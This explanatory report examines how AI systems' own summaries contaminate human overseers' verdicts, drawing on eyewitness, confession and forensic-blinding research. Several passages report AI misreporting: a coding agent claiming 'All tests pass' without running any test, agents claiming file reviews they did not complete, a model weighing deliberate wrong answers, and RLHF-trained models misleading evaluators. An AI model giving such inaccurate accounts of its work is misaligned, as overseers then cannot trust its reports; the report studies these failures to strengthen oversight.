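# Keeping human overseers independent of the AI systems they judge

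## What does it mean for an overseer to be contaminated?

An overseer is someone whose verdict on an AI system's output or conduct is used to train, approve, restrict or correct that system. These verdicts influence which answers a developer rewards in training and whether a finished model is put into use. Most overseers read the system's own account of its work before they decide, and that account can shift their verdict for reasons unrelated to the quality of the work. Criminal investigators face the same problem with witnesses who have heard other people's versions of an event, and with forensic examiners who know which suspect the police favour. They have responded with rules about who learns what, and when. Whether such rules would help people who judge AI is still largely an open question.

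One ordinary oversight task is checking the report of a coding agent, an AI system that edits files and runs commands with little supervision. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) describes an agent in a collection of real programming sessions that finished a task and reported, "All tests pass." The paper compares this claim with the log, the list of commands that the surrounding software records as the agent issues them. Of the twelve actions in the relevant part of the log, some opened files, and every command the agent ran was a text search through the test files, so it never ran a test.

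Suppose that two reviewers check this session. One reads the summary and then the log, sees a dozen operations around the test files, takes them for the test run she has just read about, and passes the work. Her colleague receives only the log, looks for a test run, finds none and fails the work. People do make the first reviewer's kind of mistake. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant who read in an agent's record that it had put three items in a shopping cart, and believed it, although the browser window showed two.

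### Who the overseers are and what they read

In debate, a judge decides between two AI systems that argue for opposite answers to a question. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which one AI argues for a single answer; in open consultancy, the AI picks that answer itself. In both, the judge works mainly from text that an AI wrote to persuade. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, describe the ideal judge as one who starts neutral and does not know which side the model under evaluation favours. They doubt that this will often be possible in practice, since judges may see or guess the model's answer, and may assume that a model worth paying someone to evaluate must be good.

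Evaluators measure what a model can do, or how safely it behaves, often before release. They work from logs, which can contain far more of the model's own writing than the list of commands in the example above. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) says a log can include the model's replies, its written reasoning, its tool calls and scores from earlier analyses. Nobody can read thousands of these logs in full, so evaluators use automated scanners, many of them language models, to find the passages a person should read. Red-team reviewers read similar transcripts, in which testers have tried to provoke harmful behaviour, and decide whether the model misbehaved. These transcripts often include the model's justification for what it did.

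Annotators who label texts or images increasingly receive suggested labels from a model. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) tested the effect of such suggestions in an experiment with 410 crowdworkers. Those who saw them adopted them readily, and the distribution of their labels came to resemble the model's. Models then scored much higher against these labels than against labels from unassisted people.

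Keeping the model's words away from overseers altogether would deprive evaluators of evidence they need. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that evaluators cannot tell from a pass or fail result whether an agent fixed a bug or copied the fix from the project's history. It also cites a model that considered, in its written reasoning, answering questions wrongly on purpose before it gave honest answers, which no outcome score would have revealed. But the same text that serves as evidence also serves as advocacy. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) describes the extreme form as substitution, where the system that acted also produces the explanation, the validation and the statement of confidence that people use to justify its action.

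### When a changed mind counts as contamination

Contamination is a change in an overseer's judgment that is caused by exposure to the judged system's claims but not justified by the evidence they provide. The lack of justification matters most, because legitimate persuasion can also change a verdict. If an agent's summary directs a reviewer to a repair she had overlooked, and she opens the file and finds that the repair works, she should change her mind.

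Probability theory gives "warranted" a precise meaning. A claim should multiply the odds an overseer assigns to a proposition by the ratio

P(system makes the claim | proposition true) ÷ P(system makes the claim | proposition false).

If an agent would write "all tests pass" equally often whether or not it had run them, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the sentence is no evidence that it ran them. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models file-review tasks. In 366 of 1,140 runs (32%), at least one line of every file reached the agent. In another 409 runs, the agent explicitly claimed a complete review that it had not carried out. Suppose, generously, that the agent made the same claim in all 366 complete runs. A reviewer who reads the claim should then raise her estimate that the review was complete from 32%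 to only about 47% (366 out of 775). If she becomes nearly certain, she is more confident than the evidence warrants, even when the agent did read everything. Smyth and colleagues designed their tasks to make thorough reading laborious, so the ratio will differ elsewhere.

Overseers rarely have such frequencies. Experimenters can instead test whether the change is just as large when the claim is false. People who respond to real evidence in a claim should move further towards true claims than false ones. Recchia and colleagues hypothesized that people would shift less towards a model's answer when it was wrong, because the answer would then be less consistent with the model's knowledge. The test needs many items. Their model was right on 75% of the questions, so someone who sensibly deferred to it would still be misled on the rest.

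The clearest demonstrations so far come from AI judges, not people. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) had language models judge whether agents had completed their tasks, using tools to inspect the results. They then repeated each judgment with an added note saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and reached the opposite verdict. The note had no bearing on the truth. One judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly. With the note added, it confirmed the same 200 rows but failed the run. Across four judges and five sets of tasks, the note overturned up to 40% of correct verdicts. They presented the note as another reviewer's opinion, not as the agent's own report, so an independent verdict must be formed before, or without, exposure to either.

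The influence also does not require an attempt to deceive. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) found that attaching a plausible explanation to wrong answers lowered the rate at which 14 AI judges rejected them by an average of 12.7 percentage points. Deliberately persuasive explanations lowered it by 12.5 points, so making the explanations persuasive had no added effect. Two of the judges rejected more wrong answers instead.

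Experiments of this kind are easy to run on software, because a researcher can give the same model the same item with and without the cue. A person who has read a summary cannot unread it, so studies of people compare separate groups or have one group judge twice with a gap between. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) used a gap of two weeks.

There is no established research field called overseer contamination. In AI evaluation, "contamination" usually means that test questions have leaked into a model's training data and inflated its scores, and *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) uses the word this way. The evidence on overseers comes from neighbouring fields, including research on automation, the psychology of advice-taking, medical decision support and scalable oversight (the study of how weaker judges can supervise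 stronger AI systems). Recchia and colleagues note that researchers have studied the relevant biases widely in human-computer interaction but rarely in scalable oversight. Much of what this report draws from investigative practice is therefore argument by analogy.

### Three harms

The most obvious harm is a wrong verdict on the item being judged. If the system is trained on those verdicts, it also learns from the error. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) examined models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that rewards outputs people approve of. After this training, the models were more convincing but no more correct, and evaluators' error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5% on a question-answering task and from 31.3% to 45.7% on a programming task. Those models are old by now, but people can still catch AI errors. The reviewers in *AI Assistance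 for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) caught most of their AI assistant's mistakes.

Contamination can also make reviewers less independent of one another. Suppose two reviewers each miss one faulty run in ten. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss about one faulty run in a hundred. If the same persuasive summaries mislead them both, they may both miss one in ten, and the second reviewer adds nothing. This can happen even if neither has become less accurate. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) makes this point about forecasting, where shared errors spoil pooled estimates. Many people privately consulting the same AI is a new way for such errors to spread. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) raises the same worry about scientific referees who read AI-written reviews.

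The value of an overseer's independence depends on which errors it prevents. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten datasets in which people made decisions with or without AI advice. It simulated a procedure in which a person and an AI judge separately and a second person, also unaided, settles disagreements. This procedure beat the usual arrangement, in which the AI advises and the person decides, by 4.45 percentage points, mainly because advised people ignored good advice. On items where the AI was wrong, the procedure did worse than the usual arrangement. The study supports independent judgment as a way to combine people with a mostly accurate AI, but gives less support to the idea that bad advice is what usually reduces accuracy.

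The third harm is carry-over, an influence that persists when the person later judges without the AI. A reviewer who has learnt from agents' summaries to count a search through test files as testing may approve the next such log even without a summary. Carry-over can also be beneficial. In *Tool and Trainer?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) taught 576 medical novices to diagnose lung cancer from scans. Those who had AI help on earlier cases did better and shared fewer errors on later cases without it. Help during initial training was associated with more shared errors than help during the diagnostic work itself. A person may retain skill or the system's mistakes, and only a test without the AI can show which.

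### The biases at work

Three familiar biases could each have led the first reviewer to pass the session. One is anchoring, in which a value or answer seen early pulls a later estimate towards it. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1974 that even an irrelevant starting value has this effect. A reviewer who has read that an agent is 95% sure of its work will tend to rate the work as more likely to be correct than a reviewer who has seen no figure.

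Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without looking hard enough for evidence against it. Rosbach and colleagues divide the resulting errors into omission errors, where a person overlooks a problem because the system did not flag it, and commission errors, where a person adopts a wrong output. For example, a reviewer makes an omission error when they miss a problem because the summary mentioned no trouble and they never opened the log.

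Confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes, can occur without a machine. It can affect even an overseer who reads the whole log carefully, so more diligence alone may not help. If she already believes that the tests ran, she may count commands that touch test files as evidence for it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people who approved an agent's wrong answer often cited its "reasonable" process as their reason. The three biases overlap, and few experiments can show which one caused a given error.

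### How to measure the influence

For numerical judgments the standard measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from a person's first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

A reviewer puts the chance that a run is sound at 40%. The agent's report puts it at 80%, and she settles on 60%. The weight she gave the report is (60 − 40) ÷ (80 − 40) = 0.5, where 0 means she ignored the advice and 1 means she adopted it. Rosbach and colleagues report that people typically move about 30% of the way toward advice, while a weight near 0.5 is reasonable for advice that is well-meant and independent of one's own estimate. An agent's report on itself may not be well-meant. The measure is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, so it misses a reviewer who already agreed and only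 became more confident. Most importantly, it doesn't show whether the advice moved her closer to the truth.

After exposure to a claim, a reviewer who changes a correct verdict to a wrong one has made a harmful flip, and one who changes a wrong verdict to a correct one has made a helpful flip. In the data of Berger and colleagues, people who had the correct answer and then received wrong AI advice abandoned their answer in 20% of cases, and people who had a wrong answer and then received correct advice switched in 34%. Both kinds of flip were much rarer as a share of all decisions, at roughly 2.6% for harmful flips and about 7% for helpful ones, because the first situation arose in only 13% of all cases and the second in 21%.

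The two rates should be considered together because a safeguard can lower both. When Brown and colleagues told one AI judge to distrust any earlier verdict, harmful flips fell from 18% to 5% and helpful flips from 30% to 12%. Only about a third of the helpful flips had come from better checking. In many of the others, the judge had deferred to an earlier verdict that happened to be right, which is still contamination under the definition above.

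A third measure is the share of the AI's errors that people catch, which researchers find by planting known faults. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people program with an agent that sometimes delivered faulty code that passed the visible checks. Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 faults, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. A low catch rate may only mean that the faults were hard to find, so establishing contamination also requires a comparison group that examines the same code without the agent's account.

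Signal-detection theory, finally, separates two reasons for a missed fault. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well an overseer tells faulty work from sound work. The criterion, c, is how much evidence she demands before she calls work faulty. If H is the share of faulty runs she flags, F the share of sound runs she flags by mistake, and Z the function that converts a proportion into units of the standard normal curve, then

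d′ = Z(H) − Z(F) and c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)].

Suppose a reviewer flags 84% of faulty runs and 16% of sound ones, which gives her a d′ of 2 and a c of 0. After a month of reading confident summaries, she flags 69% of faulty runs and 7% of sound ones. Her d′ is still 2, but her c has risen to 0.5, so she tells faulty runs from sound ones as well as before but is less inclined to flag either kind. If half the runs are faulty, her accuracy falls only from 84% to 81%, but the share of faulty runs she misses nearly doubles, from 16% to 31%.

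Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, observed this kind of shift in 290 people who judged whether a given theme linked some of the words in a puzzle. AI recommendations barely changed overall accuracy or sensitivity, but they led people to accept a theme on less evidence. (Accepting more readily means a lower c in this task, where the theme is the signal, but a higher c for a reviewer looking for faults.) People who explored the evidence with AI tools but received no recommendation kept roughly the same threshold as people without AI. Participants who knew more about the task were better at telling when a theme was present, but their knowledge did not affect their threshold. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) makes the same distinction between sensitivity and threshold for AI overseers, and finds that a record of the steps behind a recommendation moves their threshold even when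 the quality of the answer stays fixed.

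## How are witnesses contaminated, and which interview safeguards protect them?

Researchers who study witnesses usually stage the event, so they know what each person saw. When a witness reports a detail that wasn't there, the researchers can often trace it to a question, a conversation or an officer's remark. Psychologists have run such experiments since the 1970s, and many police forces have changed their interviews and lineups as a result. The experiments tested people's memory of accidents and crimes rather than their judgment of AI systems.

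### How a question can change a memory

The misinformation effect occurs when someone's memory of an event becomes less accurate after they encounter misleading information about it. Elizabeth Loftus, the American psychologist who did most to establish it, published an early example with John Palmer in 1974. They showed people films of car accidents and asked how fast the cars had been going. People gave higher speeds when the question said the cars "smashed into each other" than when it said they "hit each other". *The history of an idea* (Loftus, Sutton and colleagues, 2025) recounts that a week later, people who had answered the "smashed" question were also more likely to remember broken glass, although the film showed none.

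In the best-known experiment, reported in *Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory*, Loftus, Miller and Burns (1978) showed 195 students 30 slides in which a red Datsun turned at a junction and knocked down a pedestrian. About half the students saw a stop sign at the junction and the rest saw a yield sign. All of them then answered 20 questions, one of which was whether another car had passed the Datsun while it was stopped at the stop sign or, for other students, the yield sign. For 100 of the 195, this question named the wrong sign. After 20 minutes on an unrelated story, the students looked at pairs of slides and picked the one they had seen. Among those whose question had named the right sign, 75% chose correctly, compared with 41% of those whose question had named the wrong one, which is worse than guessing.

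The question was about a passing car and presupposed the sign, so the students had little reason to check that detail. An agent's report can introduce a claim in the same way. A reviewer who reads "after the tests passed, I updated the documentation" may think only about the documentation and not check whether the tests passed.

Loftus and colleagues tested 90 more students to check whether they remembered the real sign but gave the answer they thought the experimenter wanted. After the memory test, the researchers explained the purpose of the study and asked each student which sign they had seen and which one the questionnaire had mentioned. Of the 17 students who had read about the wrong sign and then chosen wrongly, only two (12%) now answered both questions correctly.

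That check left the question open. Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues (2026), in *The misinformation effect*, repeated the work online with an accident video made in a computer game and misleading statements from supposed co-witnesses. When participants bet points on four possible answers, the effect shrank but did not disappear. Some misled people, then, are going along with what they have read, while others seem to have lost access to the original memory. This matters for oversight because a reviewer who knows she is deferring to a report can stop, but one who misremembers the log has no reason to doubt her memory.

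Timing and repetition also affect how readily people accept a false detail. In a further experiment from the 1978 study, 648 students took the memory test after delays ranging from nothing to a week. The misleading question did more damage when students read it just before the test than when they read it straight after the slides. Students whose questions mentioned no sign scored no better than chance within two days. The usual explanation is that people reject a false detail when they notice that it conflicts with what they remember, and conflicts are harder to notice once the memory has faded. In an experiment described in the 2025 history by Loftus and colleagues, people accepted a suggestion more often after meeting it three times than once, and more often still if it came in different forms. An agent may likewise repeat a claim in its summary, code comments and messages to the reviewer,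 though the witness studies did not test anything like that.

*What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us* pools 480 studies with 59,079 participants. The average effect was 0.735 standard deviations. If scores follow a normal curve, the average misled person did worse than about 77% of people who had not been misled. Results varied so much between studies that the review treats the effect as a group of related phenomena.

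Warnings reduce the effect of misinformation, even when they come after it. An earlier meta-analysis cited in the 2025 history found that late warnings cut the effect by nearly half on average, though in some studies they did nothing and in others they removed it completely. Warnings about a particular detail work much better than general ones, but they are hard to use in oversight because whoever gives the warning must already know which sentence in the agent's report is false, which is what the reviewer is supposed to find out.

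### Other witnesses, and praise from the police

Much of what witnesses hear after a crime comes from each other. In *Memory conformity* (2003), Gabbert, Memon and Allan showed the two members of each pair different versions of a video of a crime. Each version contained details missing from the other, but the participants believed they had watched the same video. Some pairs then discussed the event, and everyone was tested alone. Of those who had talked, 71% reported at least one detail that they could only have got from their partner. People aged 60 to 80 were no more susceptible than people aged 18 to 30.

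Witnesses who talk to each other can come to share the same false memory. This is called memory conformity, and it seems to have misled the FBI after the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, when agents searched for a second man who had supposedly been with Timothy McVeigh when he rented the truck. At first, only one of the three employees who had been in the rental shop described an accomplice, but after they had talked, the other two came to remember him too. Investigators later concluded that the first employee had probably been thinking of a different customer, so the three matching descriptions, which looked like strong corroboration, may all have come from one person's mistake.

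Discussion can also spread accurate details, which may be lost if witnesses are kept apart. *Collaborative interviewing of eyewitnesses* describes a procedure that aims to get both independent accounts and the benefits of discussion. The police interview each witness alone, then bring them together for a second interview in which they can discuss the event. By then the separate accounts are on file, and investigators can see who contributed what.

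Police officers can contaminate testimony too, even after a witness has picked someone from a lineup. In a lineup, police show the witness the suspect among fillers, people they know to be innocent. In a classic 1998 experiment by Gary Wells and Amy Bradfield, participants watched a security video and then tried to identify the culprit from photographs that did not include him, so every identification was wrong. The experimenter told some of them, "Good, you identified the suspect." These participants later said they had been much more certain of their choice than those who heard no comment. They also remembered having a better view of the culprit and paying closer attention.

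The witnesses had already picked someone when they heard the remark, so it could not have affected their choice. It did change their account of how they had made the decision, and a jury hears that account months later. The effect also occurs in real cases. In *Postidentification Feedback Affects Real Eyewitnesses*, 134 witnesses to real crimes answered questions about their memory before and after learning whether they had chosen the suspect or a filler. Their first answers helped to distinguish the two groups, and so helped to indicate who was likely to be right, but learning the result changed those answers. Wells and Bradfield found in a later experiment that the remark had less influence on people who had thought about their confidence before hearing it.

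### Confessions that contain the interrogator's knowledge

Confession contamination happens when interrogators reveal details of a crime to a suspect, who then repeats them. Brandon Garrett, an American law professor, examined the records of 40 people who had falsely confessed, all among the first 250 people in the United States whom DNA evidence cleared after conviction. Of the 40 confessions, 38 were detailed and often accurate. Garrett had expected them to be vague and full of errors, according to a book review quoted in *Confession Contamination*, a page from John E. Reid and Associates, a firm that trains interrogators. *The Substance of False Confessions* (Garrett, 2010) traced the details to the police. It is unclear whether officers supplied them on purpose, as the ABA Journal notes in *False Confessions Often Filled with Details Supplied, Perhaps Unwittingly, by Police*. Five years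 later, Garrett added 26 more false confessions in *Contaminated Confessions Revisited*.

The confessions of Henry McCollum and Leon Brown, two intellectually disabled brothers in North Carolina, are among the best-known cases of contamination. Police said that each had separately described how the victim was raped and how the killer suffocated her. Both men were innocent, and the Death Penalty Information Center's *False and Contaminated Confessions Prevalent in Death Row Exonerations* explains that the police must have told them those facts. The confessions were persuasive because they were detailed and agreed with each other, but both the detail and the agreement could have come from the interrogators.

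A detail that only the culprit and the police know is strong evidence of guilt if an innocent suspect would almost never mention it. Once an officer has mentioned it, an innocent suspect can repeat it about as easily as a guilty one, and the likelihood ratio falls towards 1. The confession reads the same either way, so a reader can't tell from the text whether an officer mentioned the detail first.

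To find out, someone has to establish who mentioned the fact first. An officer's memory is unreliable, since interrogations can last for hours and an honest officer may not notice revealing a detail. A recording of the final statement is no better, because any leak during questioning would have happened before it started. Only a recording of every conversation with the suspect about the crime, from the first minute, shows who mentioned each detail first. Even that cannot rule out that the suspect had already learned it from newspapers or neighbours.

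### Getting an account down early

The simplest interview safeguard is to ask open questions before specific ones. "What colour was his jacket?" implies that there was a man and that he wore a jacket, while "Tell me everything you saw" suggests no details of the event. Interviewers still need specific questions, because people leave out things they know, but asking the open question first gets some testimony on record before the interviewer has introduced any details.

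The cognitive interview, which Ronald Fisher and Edward Geiselman developed in the 1980s, builds on this idea. The interviewer asks the witness to picture the scene again, including surroundings and feelings, and then to report everything without editing. The interviewer doesn't interrupt. Later the witness may go through the events in a different order or from another position in the scene. In 2010, Amina Memon and colleagues reviewed 25 years of experiments and found that the method produced many more correct details than ordinary interviews, along with a small increase in wrong ones.

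Two officers don't have time to give thirty witnesses to a crime such an interview. Fiona Gabbert, Lorraine Hope and Ronald Fisher therefore turned its main instructions into a booklet, the self-administered interview, which witnesses fill in on their own soon after the event. In their experiments, people who completed it remembered more later and were less likely to accept misleading information.

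Recalling an event soon after seeing it can make a witness more suggestible, even though practice at retrieving a memory generally strengthens it. In *Recalling a Witnessed Event Increases Eyewitness Suggestibility*, Chan, Thomas and Bulevich (2009) questioned some participants about an event immediately after they watched it, then exposed all participants to misinformation. Those who had answered questions were more likely to report the false details later. This effect, now called retrieval-enhanced suggestibility, appeared in both younger and older adults.

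Chan and colleagues propose two mechanisms. Answering a question about a detail seems to make people pay more attention when that detail comes up again, so they learn the false version better. Recall also seems to leave the original memory more open to interference for a while. Either would be a problem for an overseer who examines a log, answers a checklist about it and then reads the agent's summary. The checklist would direct her attention to the summary's claims about the same details.

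Later experiments found exceptions to this. In Thomas (2010), early recall improved accuracy when people were also warned that the later information might be wrong. Perhaps people who have learned the false version well can also recognise and reject it more easily once they have a reason to. *Retrieval Does Not Always Enhance Suggestibility* (LaPaglia and Chan, 2012) found that describing a face could help witnesses identify it later, even after misinformation about it. The kind of recall may matter too. Chan and colleagues asked specific questions, whereas witnesses give a free account in the self-administered interview. Across the 480 studies in the fifty-year review, testing people before the misinformation made no significant difference.

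An early account therefore cannot be relied on to make a witness resistant to suggestion. It is more dependable as a record, because the document stays the same even if the memory changes. Investigators can compare the witness's testimony in court with the first account to see which details are new.

### Running a lineup

In 2020 Wells and five other researchers wrote nine recommendations for the American Psychology-Law Society, revising and extending a set from 1998. In the society's summary, published by Newswise, Wells says that more than 70% of DNA exonerations involved a mistaken eyewitness. Quigley-McBride and Blackall (2025), in *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity*, counted more than 200 sources supporting the recommendations, including 145 experiments.

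Several of the nine recommendations concern what happens before the witness sees any faces. Police should interview the witness as soon as possible and record the interview on video. They should put their grounds for suspecting someone in writing before placing that person in a lineup. They should choose fillers who do not make the suspect stand out, and tell the witness that the culprit may not be in the lineup.

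That last instruction addresses witnesses' strong tendency to pick somebody. In an experiment described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Injecting Science Into Police Lineups*, 54% of witnesses identified the culprit when he was in the lineup, 25% picked an innocent person and 21% picked nobody. When the researchers removed him, 68% picked an innocent person and only 32% picked nobody. Apparently, most of the witnesses who would have chosen the culprit picked the next-best match instead. Fillers limit the harm because police know at once that a witness who picks one is wrong. Filler picks also show how often witnesses guess. Even when police follow the recommended procedures, about a third of real eyewitnesses pick a filler, according to Quigley-McBride and Blackall.

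In a double-blind lineup, neither the witness nor the officer running it knows which person is the suspect. An officer who does know can steer the witness without meaning to. The National Institute of Justice's *Police Lineups* gives the example of a witness who starts to name a filler and is told, "Take your time . . . . Make sure you look at all the photos." This sensible advice does harm because the officer would probably not have given it if the witness had named the suspect. Officers who know the answer are also more likely to treat a hesitant comment as an identification when it is about the suspect rather than a filler. Blinding prevents both problems without requiring the officer to notice them.

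Small police forces sometimes have no officer available who doesn't know which person is the suspect. New Jersey's jury instructions describe a substitute in which the officer runs the procedure but must not see the photographs while the witness looks at them. The instructions also explain to jurors why blinding matters. *The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity* tested whether that explanation helped. Mock jurors became more doubtful of eyewitnesses in general (a shift in criterion, in signal detection terms) but no better at telling strong identifications from weak ones (sensitivity). This is why it is better to prevent contamination than to ask someone to correct for it afterwards.

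As soon as the witness decides, the officer should ask how confident they are and record the answer. Courts and psychologists used to regard confidence as nearly worthless, mainly because they looked at confidence in the courtroom. In many DNA exonerations, witnesses who were certain at trial had hesitated at the first lineup or had not picked the suspect at all. John Wixted and Wells later concluded that confidence at the first identification is informative about accuracy if the police have run a fair procedure. The Association for Psychological Science's *Eyewitness Confidence Can Predict Accuracy of Identifications, Researchers Find* quotes their warning that ignoring confidence can harm innocent suspects too, because a hesitant first identification is a reason for doubt.

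*The confidence-accuracy relationship for lineup decisions holds for the Dutch identification procedure* notes that confidence predicts accuracy only for witnesses who choose someone, and that Dutch guidelines advise against collecting confidence statements at all. The 2020 recommendations nevertheless call for one after every decision, even when the witness picks nobody. They also advise against showing the same suspect to the same witness twice. The first lineup leaves a memory of the suspect's face, so even an innocent suspect will look more familiar the second time, and the witness may not realize that the first lineup is the reason.

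Researchers have argued for decades about whether witnesses should see the faces in a lineup all at once or one at a time. Early laboratory work favoured the sequential lineup, which shows them one at a time. *Defending Your Lineup in Court* gives the reasoning that people who see all the faces together compare them with one another and choose the closest match, whereas people who see one face must compare it with their memory. This fitted the experiment in which witnesses moved on to the next-best face, and sequential lineups seemed to reduce false identifications.

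Critics, including Wixted, replied that sequential lineups mostly make witnesses less willing to choose anyone. This reduces both false and correct identifications, which again is a change in criterion, not sensitivity. A large field study then found only minimal differences between the two formats when police followed the other recommendations, and the 2020 document no longer favours sequential lineups. The International Association of Chiefs of Police (IACP) accepts both formats in its guidance, *Eyewitness Identification*. Practice has been slower to change. In a survey of US police agencies for the National Institute of Justice, 61% used sequential lineups, 24% used simultaneous ones, and 13% allowed either.

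Reminding witnesses that the culprit's appearance might have changed since the crime did worse. Officers used to give this reminder, but researchers withdrew the advice after experiments showed that it made uncertain witnesses more willing to choose, which increased false identifications without adding correct ones. Researchers discovered these failures only because they counted correct and incorrect identifications separately. Anyone designing AI oversight should expect some reasonable-sounding rules to fail in the same way.

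### Recording, and where the camera points

The 2020 recommendations call for video of the whole identification procedure, from the instructions to the confidence statement. The recording captures remarks that a written report would leave out, such as an officer's "take your time", and shows how long the witness took to decide. *Comparing the strength of the confidence-accuracy versus response time-accuracy relationship* found that correct identifications were faster than false ones, especially in lineups, and recommends considering speed and confidence together.

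A full recording of an interrogation can show who mentioned a fact first, but people still have to interpret it. Daniel Lassiter and colleagues began studying this in the 1980s. They filmed the same staged confession with several cameras at once, so the words and behaviour were identical in every version. One camera showed mainly the suspect, one mainly the interrogator, and one both equally. People who watched the version focused on the suspect judged the confession more voluntary than people who watched the other versions. In later experiments, judges and police officers showed the same bias.

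This happens because people tend to see whoever fills the frame as the cause of what happens. When the interrogator is out of view, his pressure is easy to overlook, even though his voice is on the tape. Lassiter's remedy was a camera position that shows both people equally. To help, a recording therefore has to be complete and give the questioner's part as much prominence as the answers.

Software that displays AI transcripts can make some parts of a log more prominent than others, much as a camera angle does in a recorded interview. An interface might show the model's final message in full but collapse the commands it ran, or show the model's answers without the prompts that led to them, even though the underlying log is complete. Lassiter's camera-angle experiments give a reason to test whether layout affects reviewers' verdicts. The test would be easy to run by showing different reviewers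 the same log in different layouts.

### The overseer as witness and as interviewer

An overseer resembles a witness when her verdict depends on what she remembers. Suppose she watches an agent work for an hour, or reads a long log in the afternoon, and writes her assessment the next morning after reading the agent's summary. She sees the summary at the worst time, when her memory has faded and she is about to rely on it. She may also accept some of its claims without noticing. The witness research suggests that she should write a free account of what the agent did before opening the summary, and state her confidence before anyone tells her that a colleague or the model agrees.

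Unlike a witness to an accident, who cannot replay it, the overseer can open the log again. That makes errors of memory easier to correct, provided that she checks, but it does not help with errors of interpretation. The reviewer who mistook a dozen text searches for a test run had the log in front of her. She was more like a fingerprint examiner, who can look at a print as often as she likes and may still see what she expects. Forensic laboratories address this problem through sequential unmasking, which is unrelated to sequential lineups despite the similar name.

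When overseers question a model, they are the interviewers and the model's testimony needs protection. (The roles can also be reversed. The 2025 history by Loftus and colleagues describes chatbots that interviewed human witnesses and left them with false memories.) Suppose an evaluator suspects that a model behaved well only because it recognised a test. She asks, "Did you do that because you realised this was an evaluation?" and the model answers yes. A language model produces its reply from the text of the conversation, which already included her hypothesis. The admission may be true, but like a contaminated confession, it only repeats what the interviewer supplied. "Why did you choose that action?" would have been a better first question. If the model then mentioned the evaluation unprompted, its answer would be more informative, though not proof, since models can be wrong about their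 own reasons.

Follow-up questions can steer a model as they steer a witness. An evaluator who asks "Are you sure?" only after unexpected answers does what the officer did with "take your time". She could prevent this by fixing her follow-ups in advance, or by having someone who does not know which answer the team expects ask the questions. Anyone who later reads the model's admission should have the whole exchange, including abandoned attempts. *Facts only the perpetrator could have known?* (2020) offers a design for testing how much seeing the whole exchange matters. Some observers heard only a mock suspect's confession, while others also heard the interview that produced it, and the researchers expected the first group to lean more towards guilt. The same comparison would work with reviewers reading model transcripts.

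An evaluator can also start new conversations from the same point in the log, as long as the system does not carry memories over, and put the open question to one copy of the model and the leading question to another. If she repeats this many times, the difference between the two sets of answers will show how much the leading question influenced the model's testimony. Police cannot make this comparison, because they cannot return a witness to the state they were in before hearing a leading question.

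## How do forensic laboratories control what an examiner knows?

A fingerprint examiner decides whether a print from a crime scene came from the same finger as a suspect's print. Crime-scene prints are often smudged or incomplete, and the police who send them usually have someone in mind. AI evaluators are in a similar position, since they are also experts judging evidence while other people supply the context and often the expected answer. Forensic researchers developed their safeguards for fingerprints, DNA, handwriting and similar evidence, and did not test them on people judging AI.

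### The Mayfield error and the first experiments

After the Madrid train bombings of March 2004, FBI examiners wrongly declared with "100%" certainty that a print from the investigation belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a Muslim lawyer from Oregon. An official review concluded that confirmation bias had played a part. *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) describes four ways the bias could have arisen. A computer search had already picked out Mayfield's print as similar. The examiners compared the two prints side by side without first analysing each one alone. They knew that Mayfield was on an FBI watch list. The examiners who verified the match also knew that a colleague had already made it.

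Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, tested whether a misleading story alone could change an expert's verdict. They studied five fingerprint experts with an average of 17 years' experience. For each expert, they took from case archives a pair of prints that the expert had declared a clear match about five years earlier. A colleague then gave the experts their own old pairs, saying they were the prints the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid bombing case. The experts had agreed months before to be tested at some unannounced time, so they took this for ordinary work. They had unlimited time and were told to ignore the background and look only at the prints. One expert declared a match again, three said the prints definitely did not match, and one said there was too little information to decide.

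Two other experts, who knew nothing about the study, had confirmed that all five pairs matched, so the three reversals were probably harmful flips. But no comparison group re-examined old prints without a story, and examiners sometimes change their minds anyway. Quigley-McBride and colleagues cite a study in which fingerprint experts who saw the same prints twice reached a different conclusion 10% of the time. If each of the five examiners had an independent 10% chance of changing, at least four would change in about one in 2,000 such experiments. Even with a 30% chance, for harder prints, this would happen only about 3% of the time. Chance is therefore a poor explanation, but with only five examiners and an unusually strong story, the study cannot establish how large the effect usually is.

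A second experiment from 2006, by Dror and Charlton, found a smaller effect. Six experts re-examined 48 pairs of prints and changed 5 of 24 earlier matches and 1 of 24 earlier exclusions (verdicts that the prints came from different people).

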